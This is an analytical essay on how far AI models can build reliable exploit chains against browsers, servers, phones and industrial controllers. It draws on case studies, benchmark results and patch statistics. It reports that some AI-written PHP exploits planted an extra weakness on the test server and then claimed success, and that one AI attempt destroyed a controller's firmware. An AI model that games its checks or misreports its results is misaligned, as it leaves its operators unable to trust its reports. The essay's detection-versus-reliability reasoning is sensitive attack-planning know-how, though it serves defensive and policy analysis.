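*Breaking into PostHog*, by Hacktron co-founder Harsh Jaiswal, describes an exploit that stalled because the laboratory copy differed from the real target. PostHog, a company that analyses how people use websites, took screenshots of web pages on servers running an outdated version of Chrome with the process sandbox off. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an exploit for a known V8 flaw, and it worked from start to finish in Jaiswal's laboratory. On the live server, a value the exploit needed was at a different place in memory.

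Anthropic released Opus 4.8 while Jaiswal was working, so he switched to it. The new model found the value and took control of the server, "with plenty of back-and-forth". The project took around 36 hours and gave Jaiswal access to PostHog's production database. He doesn't say what he contributed to the back-and-forth, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the newer model and how much from his help.

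Jaiswal's local set-up may also have matched PostHog's less closely than it could have. He lists V8's stand-alone test program as his local target, whereas PostHog used a browser that comes with Playwright, a public tool. An attacker who had copied PostHog's set-up more closely might have found the problem earlier, with a debugger at hand.

Jaiswal later used the same exploit to compare models. Grok 4.5 completed all of it without a hint. Two models that anyone can download, Kimi 2.7 and GLM 5.2, got past V8's memory sandbox but couldn't find the missing value even with hints. GLM also tended to copy memory addresses from the test machine into its exploit. An exploit built that way passes a careless lab check but fails on any other machine, so ExploitBench rearranges memory before repeating its checks.

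Forescout, which sells security for industrial equipment, ran a harder test on a programmable logic controller, a small computer that operates machinery. Its researchers had a working exploit for one model and wanted Claude to adapt it to a similar one. They had the second controller and a copy of its firmware, but no source code and no debugger on the device.

Claude succeeded with a lot of help from the researchers, who steered it away from dead ends, gave it readable versions of parts of the firmware and showed it where the flaw was. The final stage alone took eight hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74. Forescout admits that the same researcher could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. Daniel dos Santos, its head of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how".

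Claude found a substitute for the debugger by writing a program that measured how long the controller kept running after each attempt. The controller always crashed at the same point, whatever code the exploit carried, which suggested that the code never ran. This evidence was crude, but it helped solve the problem. Twelve minutes after the first harmless code ran, Claude had two versions that sent messages over the network.

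The researchers then asked Claude to turn the exploit into a lasting implant, and one of its attempts overwrote permanent memory and destroyed the controller. A virtual machine could have been restored in moments. Heelan's account of offline search, in which a failed attempt uses up only tokens, doesn't apply to hardware that a mistake can ruin, although a well-funded attacker can buy spares. The test also used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the best models of late 2026 could probably do more than it showed.

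### When a successful attack crashes nothing

Full access to a target doesn't help much if the builder can't recognise success. A crash usually reveals a memory error, but a logic bug makes a program break one of its own rules while running normally, for example by showing a private file to the wrong user.

Sandboxes are exposed to logic bugs because a restricted process has to request actions from a more privileged one. If the privileged process grants a request it should refuse, the attacker may escape without causing a fault that an automatic tool would detect. Kaspersky traced the Chrome sandbox escape in the March 2025 attacks to a logical error of this kind, where the sandbox meets Windows. According to Mynavi News, the last link in Anthropic's October chain for Chrome used a memory error. The chain is therefore not evidence that the model can find a logic-based escape.

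Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests this ability on old bugs. An oracle here is an automatic check that recognises a bug. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* gives the details. The researchers chose 21 logic bugs from four open-source projects: a database and three programs that handle images or compression. Claude Mythos 5 received the unrepaired source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per bug. An input counted as a success if the repaired and unrepaired programs responded to it differently. The researchers scored the inputs only after each run ended, so the model could not use the results to guide its search.

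The researchers compared four methods, first without revealing which rule the code broke and then with that rule supplied. In code review, the model reads the program and tests for suspected flaws. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue that the code always follows its rules. The other two methods each combine the model with an older tool, either fuzzing, which tries huge numbers of varied inputs, or symbolic execution.

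| Method | Bugs found, rule withheld | Bugs found, rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |

The jump from 11 to 20 shows that the hard part was working out which rule the code might be breaking. An expert can often state such a rule in a sentence. The overall rule for a sandbox is known, which is that a restricted process must not reach the user's files. But a browser enforces it through many smaller rules that may not be written down anywhere, so a model looking for an escape is probably in a situation between those in the two columns.

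Newer models found more bugs in code review when the rule was withheld. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the gain may come from memory, because Opus 5 and later models could recall at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024 without seeing any code. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Mythos 5.2 found 56 per cent of these bugs, compared with 83 per cent of the others.

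None of the 21 bugs was in a sandbox, but the researchers also looked for new bugs in software that enforces security barriers. Code review uncovered a macOS flaw that could give a local user full control. Correctness proofs exposed more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. An exploit chain has to cross barriers like these, but Help Net Security doesn't report that the model built a chain from the new flaws.

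Models can also write some of the missing checks. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that infers a Python program's rules from its code and documentation and turns them into automatic tests. But rules inferred from faulty code may include the fault.

Limited access to the target often matters less once someone has found a logic bug. The exploit may not need memory addresses, so it can work the same way on the target as on the builder's own copy of the software.

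### iPhones, baseband chips and hypervisors

There is the least evidence about AI's ability to attack the targets that are hardest to debug, such as iPhones. Anthropic's Safari attack affected iPhones but stayed inside the browser, so it doesn't show that a model can escape an iPhone's sandboxes. Apple lends approved researchers special iPhones that allow debugging, but other exploit builders have to find their own way to get that access.

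In April, Mythos Preview attacked a hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. The attack corrupted the host's memory but never became a working exploit. A phone's baseband chip, which handles its radio connection, runs its own closed firmware. None of Anthropic's five October attacks, OpenAI's two long tests, or the Chrome chains from XBOW and Calif targeted baseband chips, so they give no direct evidence about them.

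The table puts the target classes in rough order, from the most observable to the least.

| Target | What the builder can usually see | Best documented AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source software on the builder's machine | Source code, debugger, unlimited resets | Full browser chains: XBOW with experts, Anthropic almost unaided on its own account |
| Hypervisors | Debugger and resets for many, source code for some | Memory corruption on the host, no working exploit |
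| Windows | Debugger and resets, no source code | Full control from an ordinary account with 8 of 21 known flaws |
| Android phones | Much of the source code, a phone to test on | Photographs from a locked Pixel 9, on Anthropic's account |
| iPhones | Some source code, restricted debugging | A Safari attack that stayed in the browser |
| Industrial controllers | Firmware and crashes | One exploit adapted from a similar model, with heavy human help |
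| Baseband chips | Firmware, rarely a debugger | None in the projects named above |
| Other people's servers | Little beyond whether the attack worked | Control of a PostHog server through a known flaw, with much human help |

The results mostly get weaker further down the table, as expected if AI depends on feedback. The hypervisor is an exception, which suggests that some targets are hard even when the builder can see them well. The choice of models also exaggerates the pattern, because Forescout and Jaiswal used weaker models than Mythos Preview. A fairer comparison would give one model the same target twice, once with source code and a debugger and once without. Netskope could do this with its own Windows program, since it has the source code, debugging tools and test machines.

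## Whether cheap repeated attempts can replace reliability

An attacker who can't inspect a target can still try an exploit on it more than once. If AI makes exploits cheap enough, an attacker might accept one that works one time in ten and retry it, which would avoid much of the work of making a chain reliable. Whether this is practical depends on what happens when an attempt fails.

### Why buyers pay for reliability

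US government buyers may insist on tests of how often an exploit fails, according to *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a study of the exploit trade for the Atlantic Council think tank (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025). A failed exploit may leave suspicious traces on the device, which can alert the victim and lead the software's maker to the flaw.

A zero-day can be worth far more than access to one victim. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that zero-day exploits lasted seven years on average before someone discovered them. About a quarter lasted no more than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The study predates AI bug hunting, so the average is probably shorter now, but one visible crash can still deprive an attacker of years of use.

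Testing takes time, during which the software maker may find and fix the flaw, and an outside tester may be a competitor who could steal the exploit. DeSombre Bernsen estimates that the whole process of creating a zero-day exploit for a widely used product takes six to 18 months of full-time work. In Calif's three-month Chrome project, tuning for reliability took roughly a sixth of the time, and the models did most of that tuning.

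Tests are stricter when the customer will accept less risk, but few reliability percentages are public because most of the contracts are secret. DeSombre Bernsen argues that American buyers spend too much on exquisite exploits because they value accuracy and stealth so highly, while China gets more from each exploit by continuing to use it after the flaw is known. The demand for near-perfect reliability therefore partly reflects American buyers' preferences, and other attackers may settle for less.

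### Failing in private and failing on a victim

People easily confuse the success rate for building an exploit with the success rate for using one. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 72.4 per cent of attempts. That figure doesn't measure how often any one of those exploits would work on a stranger's computer.

In the offline search that Heelan describes, the builder can discard the failures and keep the first success. If each session has a 10 per cent chance of producing an exploit, ten independent sessions have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one, which may then work nearly every time. If the exploit itself works only 10 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts on a victim also have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but the attacker has to go through the failures again with every new victim, and somebody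 else can see each failure.

Calif built one exploit that takes about 2,000 requests to gain control of a server. It targets a different PHP flaw from those patched in October 2026. The number of requests hardly matters in a laboratory, but on a real server, if each request had a one-in-1,000 chance of alerting the owner, the attack would finish unnoticed only about 14 per cent of the time. Calif considered the exploit of limited practical use anyway, because it works only on servers that run an uncommon kind of code.

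### The odds of succeeding before detection

Chains are harder to make reliable because every link has to work. If each of five links works 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain works about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). For the chain to reach 90 per cent, each link has to work about 98 per cent of the time.

Suppose an attacker keeps trying until the attack either succeeds or the victim notices. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that the victim notices a failed one. An attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails unnoticed with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), which puts the attacker back at the start. The overall chance of success, S, therefore satisfies S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives

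S = p/(1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Reliability of the exploit | 1% of failures noticed | 5% of failures noticed | 50% of failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 18% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 67% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Repetition substitutes well for reliability only when victims rarely notice failed attempts. Anthropic's October attack on Linux, with its 53-minute run, seems to belong near the left of the table because a failed attempt only broke a connection. An attack that repeatedly crashes a phone's browser in front of a wary owner belongs on the right.

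The formula doesn't include the price of an attempt. Cheaper computing lets an attacker make more attempts, but the extra attempts don't help if detection ends the attack before they can be used. To improve the odds, the attacker has to raise p or lower d. At low reliability, halving d helps about as much as doubling p.

The gap is wider for an attacker who wants to use the same exploit on many people. Suppose the attacker tries each victim once, the exploit works with probability p, and each failure has probability d of exposing the flaw and ending the campaign. The expected number of successes before that happens is p/((1 − p)d). If d is 5 per cent, an exploit that works 10 per cent of the time gets about two victims on average, while one that works 90 per cent of the time gets 180. This ninefold increase in reliability multiplies the number of victims by 81, which helps explain why buyers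 pay for it.

If AI makes new chains cheap to build, however, attackers can more easily replace an exposed flaw. An attacker with 20 spare chains can lose one and use another, but switching chains won't make an alerted victim less watchful.

### When every attempt fails for the same reason

The formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is often untrue. Suppose an exploit always works on one server in ten, because of how that server is set up, and never works on the other nine. Its average success rate is 10 per cent, and ten attempts on one randomly chosen server have the same 10 per cent chance of success. An attacker who spreads the ten attempts over ten servers chosen at random has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, as the formula predicts.

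The PHP flaws that Calif found with OpenAI's tools, known as PHP2Shell, are an example of this. PHP's developers rushed out fixes on 21 October 2026 after details leaked. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* explains that, for the attack to work, the attacker needs to know how memory is laid out in the target's build of PHP, which is hard to learn remotely without crashing the program. An exploit written for the wrong build will fail no matter how many times the attacker sends it.

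About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Millions of attempts would have produced hundreds of break-ins if each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of success. Some break-ins may have gone unnoticed, and many of the attempts were probably only probes or hit servers that were already fixed. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that counts of attempts "measured the wrong thing", because they don't show how many servers attackers took over.

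Shared builds can also help the attacker. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that many of the tens of millions of vulnerable servers ran the same version. An attacker who solves the problem for one common build has solved it for every server running that build.

Something like this may explain the attacks that did succeed. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* relays a report from the security company Dream that Chinese attackers broke into 25 servers by combining the PHP flaws with a known Linux flaw that gave them full control. They focused on one maker's firewalls, starting with a list of about 19,000, and the chain took less than 15 minutes to run. These figures don't give a success rate, because the attackers may have tried only a few of the firewalls on the list. Dream found AI tools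 on the attackers' systems but didn't think AI had run the operation by itself.

### Which attackers can afford to fail

Criminals who will take money from any victim can try another target when an attack fails, so they have less need for a reliable exploit. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that extortionists also can't use a zero-day quietly for long, because they have to tell their victims about the break-in. He says "their best option is rapid deployment". A criminal who expects to lose use of the flaw within days has little reason to spend weeks perfecting the exploit.

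An attacker spying on one particular person cannot switch to another target when an attempt fails. If that person is cautious and opens only one malicious link before becoming suspicious, the attacker cannot try again either, so the operation's chance of success equals the chain's reliability, which is 59 per cent for the five-link chain above.

Many spies fall between these cases. The attackers in Dream's account apparently wanted access to organisations connected to the US government, and any of several firewalls could have provided it. They also used flaws that were already public, so being detected could lose them a victim but would not reveal an unknown flaw.

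Google's analysts say current AI attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* adds that invented details and noisy behaviour can make these tools unreliable, so Google expects stealthy espionage groups to use them selectively. That forecast is about whole attacks, so a group could still use AI to build an exploit in private and have people carry out the operation.

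### How reliable AI-built exploits are

Calif reports the highest success rate, nearly 100 per cent for its Chrome chain, but the team does not give the number of runs in its account of the tuning. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an exploit works at least 90 per cent of the time, a tester needs 29 successes in a row, and 299 to show that it works at least 99 per cent of the time.

Most public demonstrations show one success, which proves very little about reliability. An exploit that works one time in 20 can look perfect if its builder records only the successful run. ExploitBench's repeated checks offer somewhat better evidence. In those checks, Mythos Preview's exploit for one flaw was more dependable than the public ones.

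Results from real attacks are mixed. In May 2026 Google reported a criminal group's zero-day exploit that AI had probably helped to write. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) notes that the group planned to use it on many victims, but that the group's implementation errors probably interfered. In August, a campaign against the print-server software PaperCut hit hundreds of organisations by chaining two flaws, four days after the flaws were disclosed. GreyNoise, a security company cited by TechRadar, thinks the attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits. The figure comes without a count of failed attempts, but the exploits evidently worked on many real servers.

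The PHP patches led to the largest collection of failed exploits. Ten hours after the disclosure, Taylor wrote in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* (2026) that the code-sharing site GitHub already held "literally thousands" of supposed exploits and that none worked on a standard PHP installation. Google counted fewer, reporting hundreds of demonstrations that didn't work, each of which defenders had to check (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). On 23 October, Greig reported in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (2026) that dozens of experts knew of no successful attack and that most demonstrations worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos had announced a success and then retracted it.

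Taylor found that in some of these demonstrations the model had added another serious weakness to the test server and then reported success. The transcript looked convincing to the person running the model, but the attack would fail anywhere else. Beek similarly described many of the demonstrations as "clearly AI-generated by people without the subject matter expertise to make them work".

These failures are weak evidence about what the best models can do, because nobody knows which models produced most of the demonstrations or how long those models ran. Two of the models in Hacktron's test also adapted a working PHP exploit to a different site. But the failures count against the idea that anyone with a chatbot can now produce a dependable exploit, because someone still had to recognise that the result was false.

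### Whether models can climb towards reliability

Reliability looks like an ideal goal for automated search because it can be measured as a number. A program can restore a virtual machine, run the exploit, record the result and repeat this all night. An agent can then keep any change that raises the score, as in Pedhapati's hill climbing. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 435 runs of each exploit to distinguish one that works 95 per cent of the time from one that works 90 per cent. If a run lasts a minute, 50 virtual machines can finish all 870 in under 20 minutes. Calif's experience supports this view, and its researchers list repeated tuning among the procedural tasks AI excels at.

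The objection is that the score measures reliability on the test machines, but the attacker needs the exploit to work on the victim's machine. An exploit that works every time on one configuration will work on only 30 per cent of targets if only 30 per cent share that configuration. More tuning in the same laboratory can't raise that figure, and may lower it by fitting the exploit more closely to the test machine. Jaiswal's exploit for PostHog passed every stage in his laboratory and then stalled on the live server. In their November advisory, quoted in Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*, PHP's developers are careful to describe code execution through one new flaw as demonstrated "locally", with known memory addresses and further assumptions about the configuration.

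Better tests address part of the objection. A builder can vary the software versions, settings and memory layouts between runs. They can also put the checker on a separate machine that the model can't alter, which would have caught the false PHP successes. Setting up these tests takes skill, but other projects can reuse them. Crashes are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether a particular victim would notice them.

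Laboratory testing can't show how the real targets are set up. That matters less for products that are nearly identical everywhere. A phone maker sells a few models, and most owners run one of a few recent versions of its software, so an exploit's reliability on a test phone should carry over fairly well to theirs. Web servers vary much more, as the PHP attackers found. It may therefore be easier for models to make an exploit reliable on phones than on servers, even though phones are harder to break into and their owners are more likely to notice a crash.

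## Whether hardening will outpace AI

Many defenders expect memory-safe languages, hardware checks and further sandboxes to lengthen and complicate exploit chains faster than AI makes each link easier to build. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* predicts that the hardware defence of that name will make exploit chains "significantly more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain". Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) predicts just as confidently that fast fixes and structural defences will keep defenders ahead in Chrome. Both companies are describing their own products. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to benefit most in the end, but only after a period that "may be tumultuous".

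### What each defence takes from an attacker

Browsers and operating systems are written largely in C and C++, where a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite memory. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could contain such mistakes, leaving attackers fewer flaws to exploit. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) estimates about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Android's C and C++ code, compared with 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's yearly total of such vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024.

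The figure of 0.2 comes from a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines. Luck can't explain the gap with C and C++, because finding only one flaw in that much code would be unlikely if the true rate were above about one per million lines. But people have been searching the older C and C++ code for much longer, so the gap may narrow. Rust also does little to prevent logic bugs. Early in 2026, Google's AI agents found a 13-year-old Chrome flaw, apparently a logic bug, that let a compromised renderer make the browser read the user's files.

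Google has rewritten in Rust the parts of Chrome that read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts, but most of the browser is still C++. It is adding runtime checks to the C++ code and expects such checks to reach "diminishing marginal returns within the next few years", partly because they slow the browser down.

Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) makes memory bugs harder to exploit but doesn't remove them. The system gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and the processor allows access only if the request carries the matching tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so writing past the end of one block crashes the program. The system changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, so old references to it no longer work.

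Apple's attack team tried to rebuild real exploit chains from the previous three years on systems protected by MIE, and failed even when it substituted other flaws. Chain builders normally rely on such substitutions, as XBOW did when it learned that Google already knew about one of its flaws. Apple says that an attacker who loses one step under MIE often has to start again with entirely new flaws.

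V8's memory sandbox usually costs the attacker an extra link, though Mythos Preview's ExploitBench results show that it is not a reliable stop.

Deleting old code removes every flaw in it at once. Information Age reports that Google announced in October 2025 that Chrome would drop libxslt, a 27-year-old library that turns certain documents into web pages. Support ended on 17 November 2026. Earlier that month, Google fixed a libxslt flaw that attackers were already using. The flaw let them run code only inside Chrome's sandbox. Arni Hardarson, who reported the flaw, said that AI "helped a lot" but that he guided the research.

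### How layers multiply the work

Suppose attackers have 20 usable flaws in one layer of a browser and 12 in the next. They can form 20 × 12 = 240 possible chains. If defenders halve the number of flaws in each layer, 10 × 6 = 60 chains remain, a reduction of three-quarters. With three layers, halving the flaws in each would remove seven-eighths of the chains.

Faster fixes have the same effect. If four new flaws appear in a layer each month and each survives for five months, attackers have about 20 to choose from at any time. Halving the survival time in both layers also cuts the number of pairs by three-quarters, even if programmers make as many mistakes as before.

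However, an attacker needs only one pair that works. If each pair independently has a 10 per cent chance of producing a chain, 60 pairs almost guarantee at least one. If each has a 1 per cent chance, the attacker's chance of finding at least one falls from 91 per cent with 240 pairs to 45 per cent with 60. Halving the flaws therefore stops a determined attacker only where most pairs already fail. In July 2026, three months after Mozilla's largest round of fixes, The Hacker News' *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws* (2026) reported two more critical flaws in Firefox, with exploit code already public.

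The multiplication also fails if one flaw gets past several layers. OpenNET's *Обновление Chrome 149.0.7827.102 с устранением 17 критических уязвимстей* describes critical Chrome flaws as allowing an attacker to bypass all the browser's defences and run code outside the sandbox. It counted 39 fixes for such flaws in June 2026, more than in the previous ten years. A critical rating doesn't prove that anyone can build a working exploit, but each flaw that bypasses a layer gives attackers a route that fixes elsewhere don't close.

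New code keeps adding flaws too. Google says that scans of the whole browser can't keep up with developers' changes, and that a minor change in one place can make safe code elsewhere vulnerable. Its models therefore check changes as developers submit them. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, though Google doesn't say how many they missed.

### Whether the flaws are running out

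Defenders have used the same models to find many flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says the company fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high-severity. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Mozilla said it had not yet exhausted the supply of hidden bugs.

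Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* reports that a single release on 27 October fixed another 167 vulnerabilities. OpenAI had reported 41 of them, and 13 allowed an escape from the sandbox. Comparisons with earlier advisories are unreliable because Mozilla used to group many internally found bugs under one identifier and now lists each separately. Software makers don't have to assign identifiers to flaws they find themselves (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*).

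Chrome has the longer public series. The table's June and July figures come from The Hacker News' *Three Recent Chrome Releases Fix 1,442 Flaws* (2026). The August figure comes from Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026). Two more come from Google's post of the same name for 6 October and another for 17 November. The other two come from News Wire's *Chrome 157 fixes 213 security flaws, with AI help on 21* (2026) and PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws*.

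| Chrome release | Date in 2026 | Security fixes | Finders, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 and 150 | June | 1,072 | Not broken down |
| 151 | 29 July | 370 | Google found 349 |
| 152 | 25 August | 327 | Not broken down |
| 155 | 6 October | 247 | Not broken down |
| 157 | 3 November | 213 | 21 credit AI tools from Anthropic or OpenAI |
| 158 | 17 November | 204 | Not broken down |
| 158, security update | 1 December | 229 | One Anthropic researcher reported 10 of the 21 critical flaws |

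Google began releasing new versions of Chrome twice as often, so the number of fixes per version fell even though the weekly rate rose. Chrome 152 came about four weeks after its predecessor and had 327 fixes, or roughly 85 a week. Chrome 157 and 158 each came after two weeks and had just over 100 fixes a week. These counts leave out smaller updates between versions, but they give no sign that flaws are running out.

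Attackers are still finding flaws to exploit. Google had patched its sixth Chrome zero-day of the year by early September, after more than 1,700 fixes since June, according to Infostart's *Vészfrissítést adtak ki a Google Chrome-hoz, érdemes mielőbb telepíteni* (2026). The libxslt flaw followed in November.

A better measure would be how often independent teams find the same flaws. If one team finds 100, another finds 60 and 20 are on both lists, the first team has found a third of the second team's flaws. That suggests its 100 are about a third of all the flaws, for a total of about 300. As flaws run out, the lists should overlap more. XBOW found a flaw that Google already knew about, which is one such overlap, but Google's release notes don't show how many teams found each flaw. Teams using similar models would also tend to find the same flaws, which would make the number of remaining flaws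 look smaller than it is.

Fixing vulnerabilities has sped up less evenly than finding them. Google's AI agents now draft fixes for most vulnerabilities, criticise one another's drafts and write tests before a developer reviews the result. Google says sorting, fixing, testing and releasing take one to two days. Yet fixes for the six critical flaws in its release notes of 17 November reached users 22 to 63 days after the flaws were reported. The August release fixed at least six critical flaws that Google itself had found in late May. The figure of one to two days may describe only the most urgent cases.

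Each fix also gives attackers a clue about the flaw it repairs. Chrome's code is public, and Google says a fix typically appears there weeks before most users receive it. Xiao and colleagues showed that Mythos Preview could turn some patches into exploits within hours, so a surge of fixes can also briefly help attackers. Google is testing two security releases a week and developing a way to update Chrome without restarting it.

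### Tedious defences and hard barriers

Some mitigations stop attackers mainly by making an exploit tedious to build. Carlini and colleagues expect these to become "considerably weaker", because models work through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to keep their value, and give as examples unpredictable memory addresses and the rule that a program can't both write to a piece of memory and run it as code.

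One of their own Linux exploits supports the first half of the forecast. A kernel defence limited which parts of kernel memory the attack could read. Mythos Preview read only the permitted parts and worked out the rest in a long series of small steps, with no human help after the prompt.

The second half is harder to accept as stated. Several of the same model's Linux chains used another vulnerability to reveal unpredictable addresses. The barrier was hard in the sense that patience alone would not have defeated it, but the attacker needed one extra flaw to cross it. If AI makes flaws easy to find, barriers of this kind become easy to cross as well. The same is true of V8's memory sandbox, which both XBOW and Anthropic's unreleased model crossed with an additional flaw.

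A defence that removes a whole method of attack seems to last better. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with template objects that the browser's privileged process relied on. Mozilla stopped fixing these cases one by one and locked the objects by default. When it later examined the logs of its AI bug hunt, it found many attempts to escape this way, all blocked by that change. The same bug hunt found other ways out of the sandbox, which makes the blocked attempts unusually direct evidence for hardening.

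MIE, which Apple spent five years building, has had a more mixed result. Calif found two vulnerabilities on 25 April 2026 and by 1 May had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a Mac with MIE enabled. Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit, but Calif says bypassing MIE autonomously "can be tricky" and credits human expertise for the bypass. The attack started from an account on the machine, so it covers only the last step of an exploit chain.

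After Apple released fixes, Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* invited people and AI systems to build exploits from the same two flaws. It called this kind of work one of the hardest benchmarks for AI-assisted exploit development. If a model succeeded unaided, that would show it can get past MIE, but not that it can find flaws that are still exploitable under MIE. The table shows the situation in December 2026.

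| Defence | What the attacker loses | Best published AI-built bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable memory addresses | Knowledge of where to write | Linux chains by Mythos Preview, unaided on Anthropic's account |
| V8's memory sandbox and Chrome's process sandbox | A direct route from the script engine to the computer | XBOW's chain with experts; Anthropic's almost unaided, on its own account |
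| MIE on Macs | Most ways of using a memory error | Calif's local attack, with experts |
| MIE on iPhones | The same | None found |
| Memory-safe languages | Most memory errors | None found; Mythos Preview corrupted memory in a hypervisor written in such a language but built no working exploit |
| Firefox's locked template objects | One route out of the sandbox | None found |
| Removal of libxslt from Chrome | Every flaw in the library | None possible through that library |

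The empty entries are weaker evidence for some defences than for others. Mozilla saw models attack the locked objects and fail, but there may have been few public attempts against MIE on iPhones, and anyone who succeeded could earn more by keeping quiet.

### Old devices and copied code

Even a perfect defence protects only the devices that have it. MIE's memory tagging needs recent chips, such as those in the iPhone 17, iPhone Air and M5 Macs, and older iPhones receive only some of its software protections. If owners replaced a quarter of their remaining older phones each year, 42 per cent of those phones would still be in use after three years. A criminal could look for them, but a spy would have to attack whatever phone the target carries.

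Browsers spread fixes faster, but many programs contain copies of Chrome's code. Infostart notes that Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi all needed their own updates for September's zero-day. Apps can lag much further behind, as Hacktron found when it attacked Discord. Removing libxslt from Chrome doesn't remove it from other programs, which Hardarson warns his flaw could also affect.

Some computers will soon stop receiving fixes. According to Tamindir, Firefox 159 no longer runs on Windows 8.1, macOS 10.14 or anything older, and Mozilla will update the last version for those systems only until March 2027. When software doesn't update, the fixes published for newer versions reveal its weaknesses. An app that still contained Chrome's code from May 2026 would have missed more than 2,600 of the fixes in the Chrome table, although some of those fixes were for flaws that entered the code after May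 2026.

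## Which attackers gain if bugs become cheap but chains still need experts

If AI makes vulnerabilities very easy to find but chaining them still takes a specialist, attackers who employ such specialists would gain most against browsers and phones, where one flaw achieves little. Criminals would gain mainly against targets where one flaw is enough, as with many servers.

### States and spyware makers

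Cheap bugs add the most chains for groups that already have many chain builders. In the earlier illustration, joining bugs took 24 of a chain's 36 expert-months, so output rose by half when finding them took no expert time. On those figures, a state agency with 40 chain builders would go from about 13 chains a year to 20, a spyware company with six would go from two to three, and a criminal gang with no chain builders would still produce none.

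Groups that have built chains before may also have unused exploits, so a newly found flaw can complete a chain that lacked only one part. BlueMoon, an exploit kit (a package of exploits that attackers can reuse), seems to have been built this way. Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* reports that four espionage groups, most of them with suspected ties to China, began using the kit within a week of one another, starting on 28 August 2026. Proofpoint sells e-mail security, and the groups e-mailed links to their victims.

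BlueMoon joined vulnerabilities across sandboxes, using two V8 flaws and a Windows flaw to let attackers run programs outside Chrome's process sandbox. It worked fully only on older versions of Windows. Google had already fixed both V8 flaws in Chrome's public source code but had not yet delivered the fixes to ordinary users. For one flaw, that gap lasted from 7 August to 3 September. Proofpoint thinks the builder worked from those public fixes. The Windows component dates from 2025, which suggests the builder added two new V8 exploits to an existing Windows exploit.

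Nobody has shown that AI built BlueMoon. Proofpoint found long comments about earlier failures, extensive logging, and a reference to a handover document of the kind AI agents use between sessions. It considers these signs consistent with AI help but not conclusive. Even if a model wrote the browser exploits, they don't show who chose to combine them with an old Windows exploit.

The case also shows that a shortage of chain builders limits the number of chains more than the number of groups that can use one. SC Media's *Chinese state-linked hackers exploit Chrome vulnerability* lists three possible suppliers: the Chinese government, a shared contractor and a commercial market. Proofpoint expects criminals to adopt the kit too, while fixed browsers are reaching users. The chain they get would work on fewer and fewer machines.

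Cheaper bugs may also change how states use their exploit chains. The four groups made little effort to hide, and their targets included commodity traders and a Vietnamese manufacturer. TechRadar's *Multiple hacking groups found using the same Chrome malware* attributes their haste to the short time left before the fixes arrived. A group that expects another chain soon also has less reason to save its current one for its most valuable targets.

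### Criminals and targets that one flaw can open

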